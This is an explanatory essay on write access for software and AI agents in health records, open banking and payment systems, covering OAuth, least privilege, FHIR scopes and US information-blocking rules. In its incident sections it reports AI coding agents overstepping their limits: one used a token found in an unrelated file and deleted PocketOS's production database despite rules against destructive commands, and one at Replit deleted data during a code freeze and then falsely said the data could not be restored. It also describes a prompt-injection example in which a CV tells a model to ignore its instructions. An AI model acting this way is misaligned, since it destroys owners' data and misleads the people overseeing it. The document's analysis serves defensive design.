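# Write permissions for AI agents in institutional databases: lessons from health records, open banking and payments

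## How software gets permission to read and change official records

Hospitals, banks and public agencies keep databases whose entries other people treat as fact. A pharmacist dispenses a drug because the medication list shows it, and a shop gets its money because the bank's ledger shows enough in the account. Outside software has been able to read many of these databases for years. In some fields it can also change them, under rules about which programs may connect, what each may do, and who bears the loss from a mistake. The same connections are now used by AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose their next steps and carry them out by calling other systems. Most of the rules that apply to agents date from when programmers wrote out every step in advance.

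An institution's system of record is the database it treats as the authoritative version of a fact. The Washington State Office of Financial Management's glossary entry, *System of Record (SOR)*, requires exactly one such system for each piece of information. The Society of American Archivists' definition, *system of record*, quotes a university policy under which every other copy is a convenience that staff must eventually destroy. It also quotes a library's explanation that having one central system reduces the risk of contradictory data. The same rule makes an error in the central system more serious, because when a copy and the official version disagree, people correct the copy.

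### Why a wrong write differs from a wrong read

Read access only lets its holder see entries. Write access lets its holder create, change or delete them, or give an instruction that changes them, such as a payment order. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished the unauthorised release of information from its unauthorised modification, and pointed out that an intruder can modify data without seeing it.

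Suppose a patient takes a blood thinner, and an outside program connected to the hospital's medication list goes wrong. If the program can only read the list, the worst it can do is pass it to someone who should not have it. That is a harm, but the list is still correct and doctors can rely on it. If the program can also change the list, it could delete the blood thinner without exposing any private information. An emergency doctor who relies on the list may then prescribe a painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding in patients on blood thinners. Meanwhile, the hospital's system sends the shortened list to the pharmacy and the family doctor, so their copies are wrong too. Someone who spots the mistake a week later can restore the entry in a minute, but finding everyone who relied on the wrong list takes longer, and the patient may already have taken the painkiller.

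A bank balance works in much the same way, except that the outside program changes it by sending a payment instruction rather than editing the figure directly. Suppose the program sends the month's rent to the wrong account. The balance drops, the real rent payment bounces, the landlord charges a late fee, and the stranger who received the money may have spent it. The bank can credit the customer, but it loses that money unless it recovers the payment from the stranger, so correcting the balance also means deciding who takes the loss.

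Reading records can also do harm, and nobody can undo a leak. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX) sets technical standards for sharing bank customers' data in North America. Its *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026) gives the example of a customer who cancels an app's access to a bank account. The app receives no new data, but its AI agent has already absorbed six months of transactions into a "memory" that it searches when it answers questions, and finding and deleting them there is harder than deleting a row in a database. A leak may be even harder to reverse than a wrong write, since a hospital can correct a medication list but cannot make a stranger forget one. The particular problem with a wrong write is that people go on to act on it through no carelessness of their own.

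### How a program gets delegated access

People used to let an app into their accounts by giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The app had to store the password, often in readable form, and could do far more in the account than its job required. Customers also could not shut out one app without changing the password, which shut out all the others. The OAuth standard replaces the password with an access token, a digital credential that a program presents with each request to show what it has been allowed to do. The program sends these requests through an API, the interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. Giving software authority to act on one's behalf in this way is called delegation.

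Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a revision still in draft in September, remove features that proved insecure and use a bank as their example. With a budgeting app, the usual sequence runs like this:

1. The app sends the customer's browser to the bank, along with the app's identifier and the scopes it wants. A scope is the part of a token that lists the permitted kinds of data and operations.
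2. The customer signs in at the bank. The app never sees the password.
3. The bank shows a consent screen with the app's name and the access it is requesting, and the customer approves or refuses.
4. If the customer approves, the bank sends the browser back to the app with a short-lived code that works once. The app exchanges the code for an access token. The bank may grant less than the app requested, in which case it must tell the app so.
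5. The app calls the bank's API and attaches the token.
6. The bank's server checks the token and, if all is well, carries out the request.

The bank can also issue a refresh token, which the app uses to get new access tokens when old ones expire. One approval can therefore give the app access for a long time, even while the customer is offline.

At the sixth step, the server has to confirm that the token has not expired, covers the data in question and carries the right scope, and that the request meets any other policy the bank has set. If a program with a read-only token tries to change something, it gets an error. OAuth defines no scopes, so each institution or industry writes its own. Health-record systems, for instance, have scopes for particular kinds of record. A customer can allow payments to one landlord and nobody else only if the bank has built a way to express that.

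In this design, as Hardt and colleagues describe it, the issuing server applies its access policies when it creates a token, and the server that holds the data can then simply validate the token. This is efficient, but it means that most of the judgement about whether a program should have access happens before the program has used it.

The server cannot check whether the customer wanted this particular action. A payment to a thief looks the same as a payment to the landlord if both fall within the scope. With the simplest kind of token, a bearer token, the server cannot tell who is calling, because anyone who gets hold of the token can use it. Stricter tokens make the caller prove that it holds a secret, which identifies the program but does not show why it is making the request. The draft also describes consent phishing, an attack in which every check succeeds. The attacker registers an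 app and sends the victim a link to the bank's real consent screen. When the victim signs in and approves, the attacker gets a valid token.

Problems can also arise without an attacker. FDX gives the hypothetical example of a legitimate agent that starts pulling a customer's full transaction history every five minutes instead of once a day. Each request is within scope, so a server that checks requests one at a time may not notice that the pattern is wrong.

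### Three separate questions

The vocabulary is unhelpful here. OAuth's name for the server that issues tokens is the "authorization server", and a lawyer could be forgiven for thinking that whatever it approves, the customer has authorised. But there are three questions to ask about any program with access to a system of record, and a valid token answers only one of them:

- What is the software technically able to do?
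- What is it legally authorised to do?
- Who pays if it goes wrong?

Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay an £80 electricity bill, and the agent sends £800 to the wrong company. If the agent's token covers payments of any size to anyone, the agent was technically able to make that payment. Whether it had legal authority depends on whether the law goes by the customer's instruction, the consent screen, or the contract behind the screen. That answer may not determine who bears the loss, because the law can make a bank pay even when its server checked everything correctly. Conversely, a doctor might have every right to let a program update a medication list, but the API might only permit reading.

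The legal questions about AI agents remain open. FDX considers it unresolved whether the law should treat an agent as a user, a service provider or a separate actor, and it excludes liability for an agent's errors from its inquiry. That limit is reasonable for a standards body, but an institution can follow the technical standard fully and still not know who will bear a loss.

### Valid authority, someone else's purpose

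The server cannot judge a program's purpose, so the usual defence is to limit what the program can do. Saltzer and Schroeder call this least privilege, meaning that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. They expected it mainly to reduce the damage when something goes wrong. A budgeting app with a read-only token cannot send money, however badly it fails. Hardt and colleagues recommend least privilege in OAuth, but institutions can decline to follow it. An AI agent that deleted data at PocketOS, a software company, used a credential that allowed more than anyone had intended.

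Least privilege does not prevent misuse, however, when a program needs the same permission that somebody misuses. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and users could tell it where to write its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the company gave it permission to write files in the directory that held them. The same directory held the billing file. When a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the company lost its billing records.

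Nobody had stolen a credential. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which one it was using. A program that has valid authority but ends up working for someone else's purpose is called a "confused deputy". Hardy adds that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody widened the compiler's permissions. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

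Hardy's remedy was to give a program a separate, unforgeable token for each file, so that it would write the user's notes with a token the user had supplied. The user could not have tricked the program into writing to the billing file, because the user had no token for that file. But this works only if the program can tell whose request it is carrying out, and a program built on a language model often cannot.

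Prompt injection is text, placed in material an AI agent reads, that causes the agent to follow someone else's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. In SQL injection, the older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. That attack has a proper fix because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

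David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". On this view, developers should assume that an attacker who can get text to the model can use every tool the model can use, and should put the firm limits in ordinary code outside the model. David C also passes on a rule that the model's privileges should be cut to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A hospital agent reading a letter from an unknown clinic would then be unable to edit medication lists. This seems right for security, but it would stop the agent from copying changes from incoming letters into the list, which is the sort of chore a hospital would want to hand over.

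*Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a guide from the US government's health IT office, describes a less drastic arrangement. It advises institutions to specify whether an AI system may only read records or may also create, update or suggest changes to them, and it mentions an agent that proposes an order for a human to sign. The human then judges the order's purpose, which the server cannot do, though how much protection this gives depends on how carefully people read what they sign.

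### What an AI agent changes

Much of this trouble is older than AI, but with AI agents, developers no longer fix the caller's steps in advance. FDX gives the example of a company that sorts customers' spending into categories and runs scripts every night to collect their transactions from a bank. The company replaces the scripts with an agent that decides which accounts to query, how far back to go and how to handle errors. The agent uses the same credentials as the scripts did and looks identical to the bank.

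The bank's server checks each call exactly as before and, as FDX argues, the calls keep the same fixed structure, so the data standard need not change just because a language model picks them. But the bank now has less reason to assume that each call serves the app's stated purpose. When a developer had written the steps of a budgeting app, the bank had good grounds to think that each call served budgeting. An agent's next call depends on what the customer asked and on whatever the agent has read since. This uncertainty is worse with write access, as in FDX's companion example, where a company with permission to move customers' money lets an agent start the transfers.

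Least privilege also gets harder to apply, because someone has to define the job before they can limit access to what it needs. For example, a customer might let an assistant see a current account for budgeting, then ask whether their insurance costs too much, which requires records outside the assistant's scope. The developer can request broad scopes at the outset, which abandons least privilege, or show a new consent screen for every new question, which interrupts the customer and eventually leads them to stop reading the screens.

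A third possibility is to let the agent handle the consent screens, the only step in the OAuth sequence that required a person's approval. In another of FDX's examples, an assistant renews an app's access after twelve months without asking anyone. Six months later, it also approves the app's request to see investment accounts, based on its own understanding of the customer's goals.

FDX expects that if the official route proves too rigid, some agents will bypass it by logging in with the customer's password. That would bring back the practice OAuth was meant to end, and if the assistant runs on the customer's own device, the bank may have no company to hold responsible. According to FDX's *AI and Open Finance* (2026), a July follow-up to the brief, some banks already see this traffic and find it hard to distinguish from that of real customers. Respondents to FDX's call for input largely agreed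 about the problems but disagreed about what to do.

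## Two cases of write access that was broader than intended

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers used. The founder, Jer Crane, published an angry account the next day, and Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account within a week. The two disagree on several points but agree that the agent presented a valid token and that Railway's server accepted it as it would any other valid token.

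### The PocketOS deletion

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When a credential there did not match, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's name for the storage attached to a program. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway's API. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups that PocketOS could see were gone.

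The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old, so every reservation and sign-up since then was missing. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment company, kept billing some newer customers for PocketOS accounts that no longer existed.

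Railway's side comes from an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that Railway later recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. Abdelwahab also confirms the command, says the agent found the token on the user's machine, and agrees that nobody had told it to delete a database. The post does not name the agent or its model, however, and the nine seconds, the staging task and the purpose of the token rest on Crane's word. On the other main points, the two accounts compare as follows:

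| Question | Crane, the day after | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| What could the token do? | Anything the API allows, in every environment | Anything in the account; it was the broadest of four kinds of access |
| Did narrower tokens exist? | No | Yes, but Railway did not make the choice obvious |
| Was there a safeguard on deletion? | No confirmation step of any kind | No way to undo a deletion made through the API |
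| Where were the backups? | On the same volume as the data | Railway also keeps copies offsite; the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| What came back? | Only the three-month-old backup | Everything |

If Abdelwahab's list of tokens is right, Crane was wrong to say that every Railway token has full power. The narrower tokens on the list restrict a program to one project or environment, for example, but Abdelwahab does not describe them as limiting what it can do there. A token for the production project alone might still have been able to delete the production volume. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, which Railway intends for outside apps acting on a user's behalf. There may have been no ordinary token that allowed only domain management, which is what PocketOS wanted.

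Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume on its dashboard 48 hours to reverse the decision, but deletions through its API, which agents tend to use, took effect immediately. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as replying that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". According to Abdelwahab, though, the API had always deleted volumes immediately, and automated scripts relied on this.

A backup protects against a misused credential only if that credential cannot also delete the backup. The token could delete the volume backups that PocketOS relied on, because wiping a Railway volume also deletes its backups, according to the documentation Crane quotes. Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and these were apparently out of the token's reach. Abdelwahab implies that they made the recovery possible. More than 30 hours after the deletion, however,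 Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that reports "significant data loss" but omits the recovery, so counting losses from such entries would overstate the loss in this case.

Railway changed the API within days. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a product notice of 1 May, announced that deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours, as on the dashboard. Railway also delays the deletion of backups. The wait applies even when owners are sure they want a volume deleted. In the support thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer asked staff in August to remove an unwanted volume, and Railway's bot replied that nobody could shorten the 48 hours.

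Abdelwahab's claim that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is too strong. The delay allows a deleted volume to be recovered if somebody notices within two days, and Crane noticed within minutes. But it doesn't protect against an agent that changes a thousand reservations inside a volume without deleting it. The tokens also remain as broad as before, since Abdelwahab promises only to review how clearly Railway explains them. The post recommends that agents use Railway's dedicated connection for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens for projects the user selects. That is better, but the PocketOS agent used a token it had found on a disk instead of an official route, and other agents can do the same wherever developers leave such tokens.

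Cursor does not seem to have published an account of the incident or announced any change because of it. PocketOS and its customers bore the immediate loss. The data was recovered, but they had already spent the Saturday rebuilding bookings by hand. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time the post appeared. Abdelwahab does not mention compensation.

### A code freeze that was only an instruction

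A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier, in July 2025, when the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent made by Replit, another coding company. The agent deleted data from the production database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. In an exchange on X afterwards, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund (SFist, 2025).

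Lemkin requested the freeze in words, which did not change the agent's access to the database. To enforce the freeze, Replit would have had to remove the agent's write access so that the database would refuse the command. Masad's main remedy did restrict access. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, which should keep live data out of reach of an agent working on an unfinished app.

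PocketOS had also relied on written instructions. According to Crane, both Cursor's built-in instructions and the company's own project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless somebody asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice and that the API and token system have to enforce the actual limits. David C likewise recommends putting firm limits in ordinary code outside the model to deal with prompt injection.

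It can be hard for users to tell whether a mode blocks an agent from making changes or only instructs it not to. Tom's Hardware reported that Replit was also working on a planning mode, in which users could discuss changes without risking their code. Cursor has marketed a Plan Mode that was supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approved its plan. Crane recounts that in December 2025, after an agent had deleted files despite explicit orders to stop, a Cursor employee admitted that the mode had a critical bug. Users who switch on such a mode have to trust that the company has built it properly. A read-only token is easier to trust, because the server that holds the data checks it on every request and the user can test it.

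The Replit case is also a reason to be wary of what agents write about their own mistakes. Lemkin's agent had said it could not restore the data, but Replit had backups and a one-click restore, and The Stack faulted Lemkin for believing the agent. Crane emphasizes a "confession" in which the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may well be what went wrong, but the command that both sides published is much better evidence, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text available to it.

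### Write access by mistake at the US Treasury

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the US Treasury, makes most of the federal government's payments. In the 2025 fiscal year it made nearly 1.3 billion, worth more than $6 trillion. Agencies send their payment orders through its Secure Payment System, where one official enters an order and a second must certify it. In early 2025 the bureau mistakenly gave a software engineer write access to this system's database instead of read-only access.

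The engineer belonged to the Treasury's team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that January to modernise federal technology. The team wanted to study how payments moved through the bureau. Staff thought this risky and drew up precautions. In *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (2025), a deputy commissioner explained that the engineer could connect only through a bureau laptop, that software logged everything done on it, and that access to the payment systems was to be read-only.

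The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) that comments on the access request switched several times between "read-only" and "read/write", ending with "read/write" before approval. Officials told the auditors that this confused the administrator who set up the account. On 31 January the administrator granted read and write access, and the bureau had no procedure for checking an account's permissions against what the approving official had agreed to. The account could now alter payment data, including the amounts. In principle, someone editing the database directly could also bypass the rule that one official enters a payment and another certifies it.

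GAO recommended that the bureau start making that comparison, and the bureau agreed. This is sensible, but it might not have caught this error. If the approved request said "read/write", an account with read and write access matched it. The plan said read-only, so someone would have had to check the account against what the job required.

The sources conflict on when staff found the mistake. Gioeli swore on 11 February 2025 that they found it on the morning of 6 February, a day after the engineer had used the database in a supervised online session. This was the only version available to Vargas, the judge in a lawsuit brought by nineteen states. *Opinion and Order* (Vargas, 2025) repeated it ten days later and barred the DOGE team from the payment systems, mainly because the states' bank details might leak. In a second *Opinion and Order* (2025), which allowed one new team member access that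 April, Vargas recalled that the rush had made the team's launch "chaotic and haphazard".

Unlike Gioeli's account, GAO's review of the account logs found that write access began on 31 January and ended on 1 February. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) also dates the correction to 1 February. In Gioeli's account, the engineer was logged in with the power to change payment records, although administrators were watching. The auditors found instead that the engineer first received a login four days after staff had corrected the permission, and so never had a chance to use it. The logs are probably the better evidence, since Gioeli was reporting on an investigation less than a week old and called its results preliminary, but it is still strange that a senior official dated the discovery five days late.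 In every account, the engineer changed nothing, and bureau officials believe the engineer never knew about the extra access.

The Inspector General attributed the mistake to human error and did not count it as an audit finding, because nobody had used the access. The same audit found that staff had followed the access rules for 19 of the 20 users it checked, so the bureau was not generally careless. But the same faulty procedure can also produce a permission that someone misuses, so GAO was right to examine it. Warren and Wyden (2026), two of the members of Congress who had requested GAO's audit, wrote to the Treasury in July to ask whether staff had ever received write access by mistake before. Their letter wrongly states that the engineer could view payment data for over a year, when by GAO's dates it was about a week.

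### Nobody checked what the credential could do

In both cases, people knew what a credential was for and wrongly assumed that it could do nothing else. Crane thought of the PocketOS token as the one for domains, and bureau staff thought of the engineer's account as read-only. Least privilege is not much help if an institution is mistaken about which privileges it has granted.

The bureau made a similar assumption about its security rules, which the engineer had never signed. GAO found that officials granted access anyway because the engineer had a bureau laptop, and they believed that staff received one only after signing. They treated possession of the laptop as proof of a signature that nobody had checked, much as a server does when it accepts a token from whoever holds it.

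Checking the permissions would not have taken long. A developer can test a new token by trying an action it should not allow, such as deleting an empty test volume, and seeing whether the server rejects the request. An administrator can list an account's privileges before handing over the login. PocketOS made no such check and learned what its token could do only when the deletion happened.

Excess permissions are also more dangerous when an agent has them. A person who believes an account is read-only has little reason to try changing anything, and the Treasury engineer apparently never tried. An agent may try any command that looks likely to finish its task, and can therefore use a permission its owner does not know about.

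It may also be hard to tell afterwards who did what, since a server cannot distinguish between an agent and a script that use the same token. The Treasury had a similar problem when the engineer's colleague on the DOGE team looked at payment data over the shoulders of bureau staff. The logs did not link those sessions to the colleague, and the bureau cannot give GAO a full list of the systems involved.

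### Would a better agent have avoided the deletion?

The objection that the PocketOS agent was simply not good enough has some merit. A competent engineer would have asked before deleting a volume to fix a credential problem. Abdelwahab argues that people know why production differs from staging, while agents often do not. Crane replies that PocketOS was already paying for the best model on the market, but that was in April 2026, and later models may be more careful.

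However, Crane, the agent's owner, did not know that the token could delete volumes, and says that Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it. The agent would have avoided the disaster if it had asked Crane for permission to delete the volume, but Crane would have given it the wrong answer about what the token could do.

A more careful agent goes wrong less often, but it can do just as much damage when it does. Suppose a company gives an agent 500 tasks a day, and the agent makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 tasks, or once every two days. An agent ten times as careful would make one every 20 days, and with an account-wide token, any of those mistakes could destroy the company's production database. A thief who copied the token from the disk could do the same damage however careful the agent was. Greater ability may also make this kind of accident more likely in some respects.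 The PocketOS agent found a way around an obstacle, and an agent that is better at finishing tasks may be better at that too.

The Treasury's mistake was in the access it granted, since the engineer did nothing wrong with the database. Much of the mistake at PocketOS was also in the access granted. But narrower access cannot prevent every accident. Some agents will need permission to delete volumes to do their job, and one of them will sooner or later choose the wrong volume. The owner then has to depend on the agent's judgement, on a person who approves each deletion, or on a delay long enough for somebody to notice.

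## Electronic health records: who may write, and who may refuse

PocketOS wanted a token that could only manage web domains, and Railway may not have offered one. American health records have a standard way to express permissions about that narrow. A hospital can use it to let an app add a blood-pressure reading but not change a prescription. The standard doesn't require anyone to grant such permissions, though, and US rules have done much more to let outside software read records than to let it change them.

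### What a scope allows

Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is the standard format and API for exchanging health data. It divides a patient's record into types of entry called resources. Blood-pressure readings and laboratory results are each an Observation, while a prescription is a MedicationRequest. A companion standard, SMART on FHIR, uses these resource names in OAuth scopes. The standards organisation HL7 publishes both standards.

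Each scope specifies whose records, which resource and which operations it covers. Greenway Health's *Authorization Scopes*, a record vendor's guide for developers, shows the older form, in which the operations were "read", "write" or an asterisk for both. HL7's *SMART App Launch* replaced these with letters: `c` for create, `r` for read, `u` for update, `d` for delete and `s` for search.

| Scope | Form | What it allows |
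|---|---|---|
| `patient/Observation.read` | Older | Reading one patient's measurements and results |
| `patient/Observation.write` | Older | Adding, changing and deleting them |
| `user/*.write` | Older | Changing anything the signed-in user may change |
| `patient/Observation.rs` | Newer | Reading and searching them |
| `patient/Observation.cu` | Newer | Adding and changing them, but not deleting them |

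The older form worked better for reading than for writing, because a program that only needed to add measurements had to request `write`, which also let it delete them. The newer form can also include a filter. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for American use, recommends that a program needing only vital signs request only the Observations in that category.

A scope sets an upper limit on what the program can do, and the user's rights can lower it. HL7's *SMART Application Launch Framework Implementation Guide Release 1.0.0* limits an app's access to the privileges of the person using it. Greenway Health gives the example of an app that requests every patient in a practice but does not get them, because its user is not allowed to see them all. So the same app can do more for a doctor than for a receptionist. If a doctor starts an agent with the `user/*.write` scope,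 the agent may be able to do nearly everything the doctor can.

Scopes can also begin with `system/`, for programs that run with nobody signed in. An agent that works through a queue of records overnight would probably use one. No user's rights can then narrow the agent's access, so the scope and the hospital's settings have to limit it. The hospital can grant an app fewer scopes than it requested, and some operations are unavailable under any scope because the record software does not support them.

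### An app that adds blood-pressure readings

Suppose a patient measures their blood pressure at home, and an app sends the readings to the hospital. The hospital gives the app the scope `patient/Observation.c`. When the app sends a reading of 128/82, the hospital's server adds it only if:

- the token is valid and its scope covers creating Observations;
- the reading is for the patient who approved the app;
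- the hospital lets patients add readings of this kind; and
- the hospital's software can accept new Observations through the API.

If the app then tries to double the dose of a blood-pressure drug, the server refuses, because nothing in the scope mentions MedicationRequest.

With `cu` instead of `c`, the app might also be able to overwrite the blood pressure of 165/100 that a nurse measured at the clinic last week. Without the `u`, however, the app cannot correct its own mistakes, so someone at the hospital has to do it.

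Even the scope `patient/Observation.c` might let an app add a false potassium level, because laboratory results are Observations too. A filter for vital signs should prevent that, but HL7's example of a filtered scope covers only reading and searching. A hospital that wants the same limit on writing should check that an app with the filtered scope can't add a fake laboratory result to a test patient's record.

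The scope also doesn't verify that a reading is right. If the patient's husband borrows her cuff, his blood pressure passes every check and goes into her record, and her doctor may raise her dose because of it. The app would then have changed a prescription it had no permission to change, through a doctor who was entitled to rely on the record. Software can also react to a reading, and participants in a 2021 federal workshop worried that a hospital's decision-support program might act on a new weight from a patient's scales.

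### Why the standard APIs only read

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that sets rules for record software, co-hosted a workshop on letting outside apps write to health records. More than 70 people attended from hospitals, record vendors, universities, government and finance. According to ONC's *Application Programming Interface (API) Write-Back Workshop Summary Report* (2021), the standard APIs that vendors provided to meet the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law on medical research and health data, were read-only and mainly served patients who wanted their own data. Most writing went through each vendor's own APIs, for apps that clinicians used, so a developer who wanted to write to the records of ten hospitals might have to do the work several times.

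Part of the reason was the order of development. Micky Tripathi, then head of ONC, wanted the industry to build read access before write access. Josh Mandel of Microsoft pointed out that the patient-access API had taken five to seven years to go from an idea to a firm requirement, because vendors had to try the standard on several systems before the government could sensibly make it compulsory.

Health records were never entirely read-only, though. In the newsletter post *HTI-5*, healthapiguy, a consultant who advises companies on these rules, points out that laboratory results and electronic prescriptions have long passed between systems through older interfaces. These carry particular messages between organisations that have arranged to exchange them. A general write API would let apps the hospital may know little about write to the record, which worried people at the workshop for several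 reasons.

One was provenance, the record of who or what made an entry, when, and on whose authority. Ben Orwoll, a children's intensive-care doctor, explained that clinicians can usually look up who recorded any item in a chart, and would need to be able to do the same for items from outside. FHIR has a resource for this. Orwoll expected people to look at the record rarely, but thought they needed to trust that it was there.

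Clinicians also feared the workload. Patti Brennan, who directed the National Library of Medicine, warned that they could "drown in data" and asked who would review what patients sent. One participant wanted all the information available without being expected to look at it all the time. That is reasonable, but hard to reconcile with the third worry, liability. If a correct blood pressure reading of 210/130 arrives on Friday night and nobody opens the record until Monday, the hospital may have to explain why it did nothing. The fear of liability for failing to act on automatically filed data appears in the workshop's notes on one case, in which patients report lasting symptoms of COVID.

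Some of these fears may be exaggerated. Participants recalled that hospitals had similar worries about letting patients see test results as soon as doctors did, which turned out to be a "non-issue" at the organisations concerned. Donna Cryer, a patient who runs the Global Liver Institute, disputed the assumption that data from a doctor's office is more accurate than the patient's own. A medication list can be wrong even if outside software can't write to it. Patients often know which drugs they have stopped taking before any doctor does, and another participant complained about the time doctors spend at every visit because they don't trust the list.

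### Outside data in a holding area

A hospital can accept outside data without putting it straight into the record. Workshop participants discussed a "holding tank" where entries would wait for review. For instance, if a patient's app reported that she had stopped taking a drug, the drug would stay on her official medication list until a nurse had checked with her.

The holding area would help most with changes to existing entries. Participants distinguished a "write", which adds something new, from a "write-back", which corrects or updates what is already there, and thought write-backs were harder to govern. They also suggested that a patient's own device readings might go into the record without review, but that someone needs to compare medications, allergies and diagnoses with the existing list. This seems about right, because a doctor may notice that a stray blood-pressure reading looks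 odd beside the others, but would see no sign that a drug had been removed from a list.

Someone has to deal with the entries in the holding area. Orwoll described a limbo in which patients think they have submitted something but nothing has happened to it. Hospitals can reduce the work by sorting what arrives. In one arrangement discussed at the workshop, a nurse receives only the abnormal readings from heart failure patients' home monitors, and a doctor then reviews them. Other suggestions were to send the care team a regular digest, or to leave routine entries until somebody next opens the chart. All of these depend on the hospital setting sensible thresholds.

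Some apps do not need to write to the record. Orwoll could see a patient's home blood pressures by opening an app that reads the monitoring company's database and the hospital's, and plots both on one chart. But this works only when the doctor thinks to open the app. For a project on breast-cancer screening, Orwoll needed to know when a patient had finished a questionnaire, so that the record system could prompt a conversation about the result. The app had to write something the system could detect, but Orwoll's record software did not support the standard way of doing so.

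AI agents make the holding area more useful and harder to run. An agent could compare ten incoming medication lists with the official one and suggest corrections in the time a nurse takes to check one list. If a person must approve each suggestion, they may arrive faster than staff can review them.

### When the law allows a refusal

US law limits the choice hospitals and vendors have by prohibiting information blocking, which roughly means interfering with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The prohibition applies to health care providers, developers of certified record software, and the networks and exchanges that carry health data, according to the definition of "actors" reproduced by Lexaris, a legal database. The health department's inspector general can fine developers up to $1 million per violation. Changing a record counts as using it, so, as healthapiguy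 stresses, the prohibition has always applied to write access.

An actor can refuse a request if an exception applies. ONC's HTI-1 rule, which took effect in 2024, made it easier to refuse requests to write. An actor may now treat a request as infeasible if its purpose is to modify health information, unless a health care provider is asking its own business associate. A business associate is a company that handles patient data on a provider's behalf, as a record vendor does for a hospital. According to the Pennsylvania Medical Society (PAMED), the condition was meant to reduce paperwork and uncertainty by sparing actors from having to work out whether another exception applied.

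The wording has an exception inside an exception, and people have found it confusing. When ONC proposed to narrow the condition in 2024, several commenters thought it was proposing to widen it. In practice, the answer depends on who is asking whom:

| Who wants to write | Who receives the request | Can the recipient rely on the 2024 condition? |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital, using an agent it has chosen | Its record vendor | No |
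| The agent's maker, on the hospital's behalf | The record vendor | No, but the vendor may check that the hospital really asked |
| The agent's maker, for itself | The record vendor | Yes |
| A patient, through an app | The hospital | Yes |

To use the condition, the actor must give its reason in writing within ten business days, according to the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. The actor does not have to show that the particular app is dangerous or that granting the request would be difficult.

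Without the condition, a hospital or vendor must prove more to justify a refusal. Under the security exception, the refusal must be tailored to a specific risk and apply consistently to everyone. The exception for preventing harm covers data that the hospital or vendor knows or reasonably suspects to be mismatched, corrupt or wrong. It can also show that a request is infeasible in the circumstances, but before refusing it must make a written record of factors such as cost and available resources. It may not count help to a competitor as a reason for refusing.

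These exceptions do not fit AI agents neatly. A hospital could probably stop an agent from editing medication lists while the agent is reading letters from outside the hospital, because that limit addresses a specific risk, prompt injection. A ban on all AI agents would be harder to describe as tailored. The exception for preventing harm is also awkward to apply, because a hospital may know that an agent gets a small share of its entries wrong without having any reason to suspect a particular entry. The overall error rate is a question for testing.

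### The attempt to remove the condition

In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the 2024 condition as part of its HTI-5 package. In the Federal Register (2025), it argued that technology for writing to records had improved quickly and that actors should no longer dismiss requests as infeasible without looking into them. It was also concerned that vendors were abusing the condition to keep other companies out of hospitals' records, including companies that worked for those hospitals. For example, a vendor may ask for confirmation that a request comes from the hospital, and ONC suspected some vendors of exploiting this option.

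The same proposal would have amended the definitions of "access" and "use" to explicitly include automated means such as autonomous AI systems. healthapiguy summarises the effect as "If a person is entitled to the data, their machine can be too", subject to the exceptions. A vendor could still have refused an agent because of a security problem, but not merely because it was an agent.

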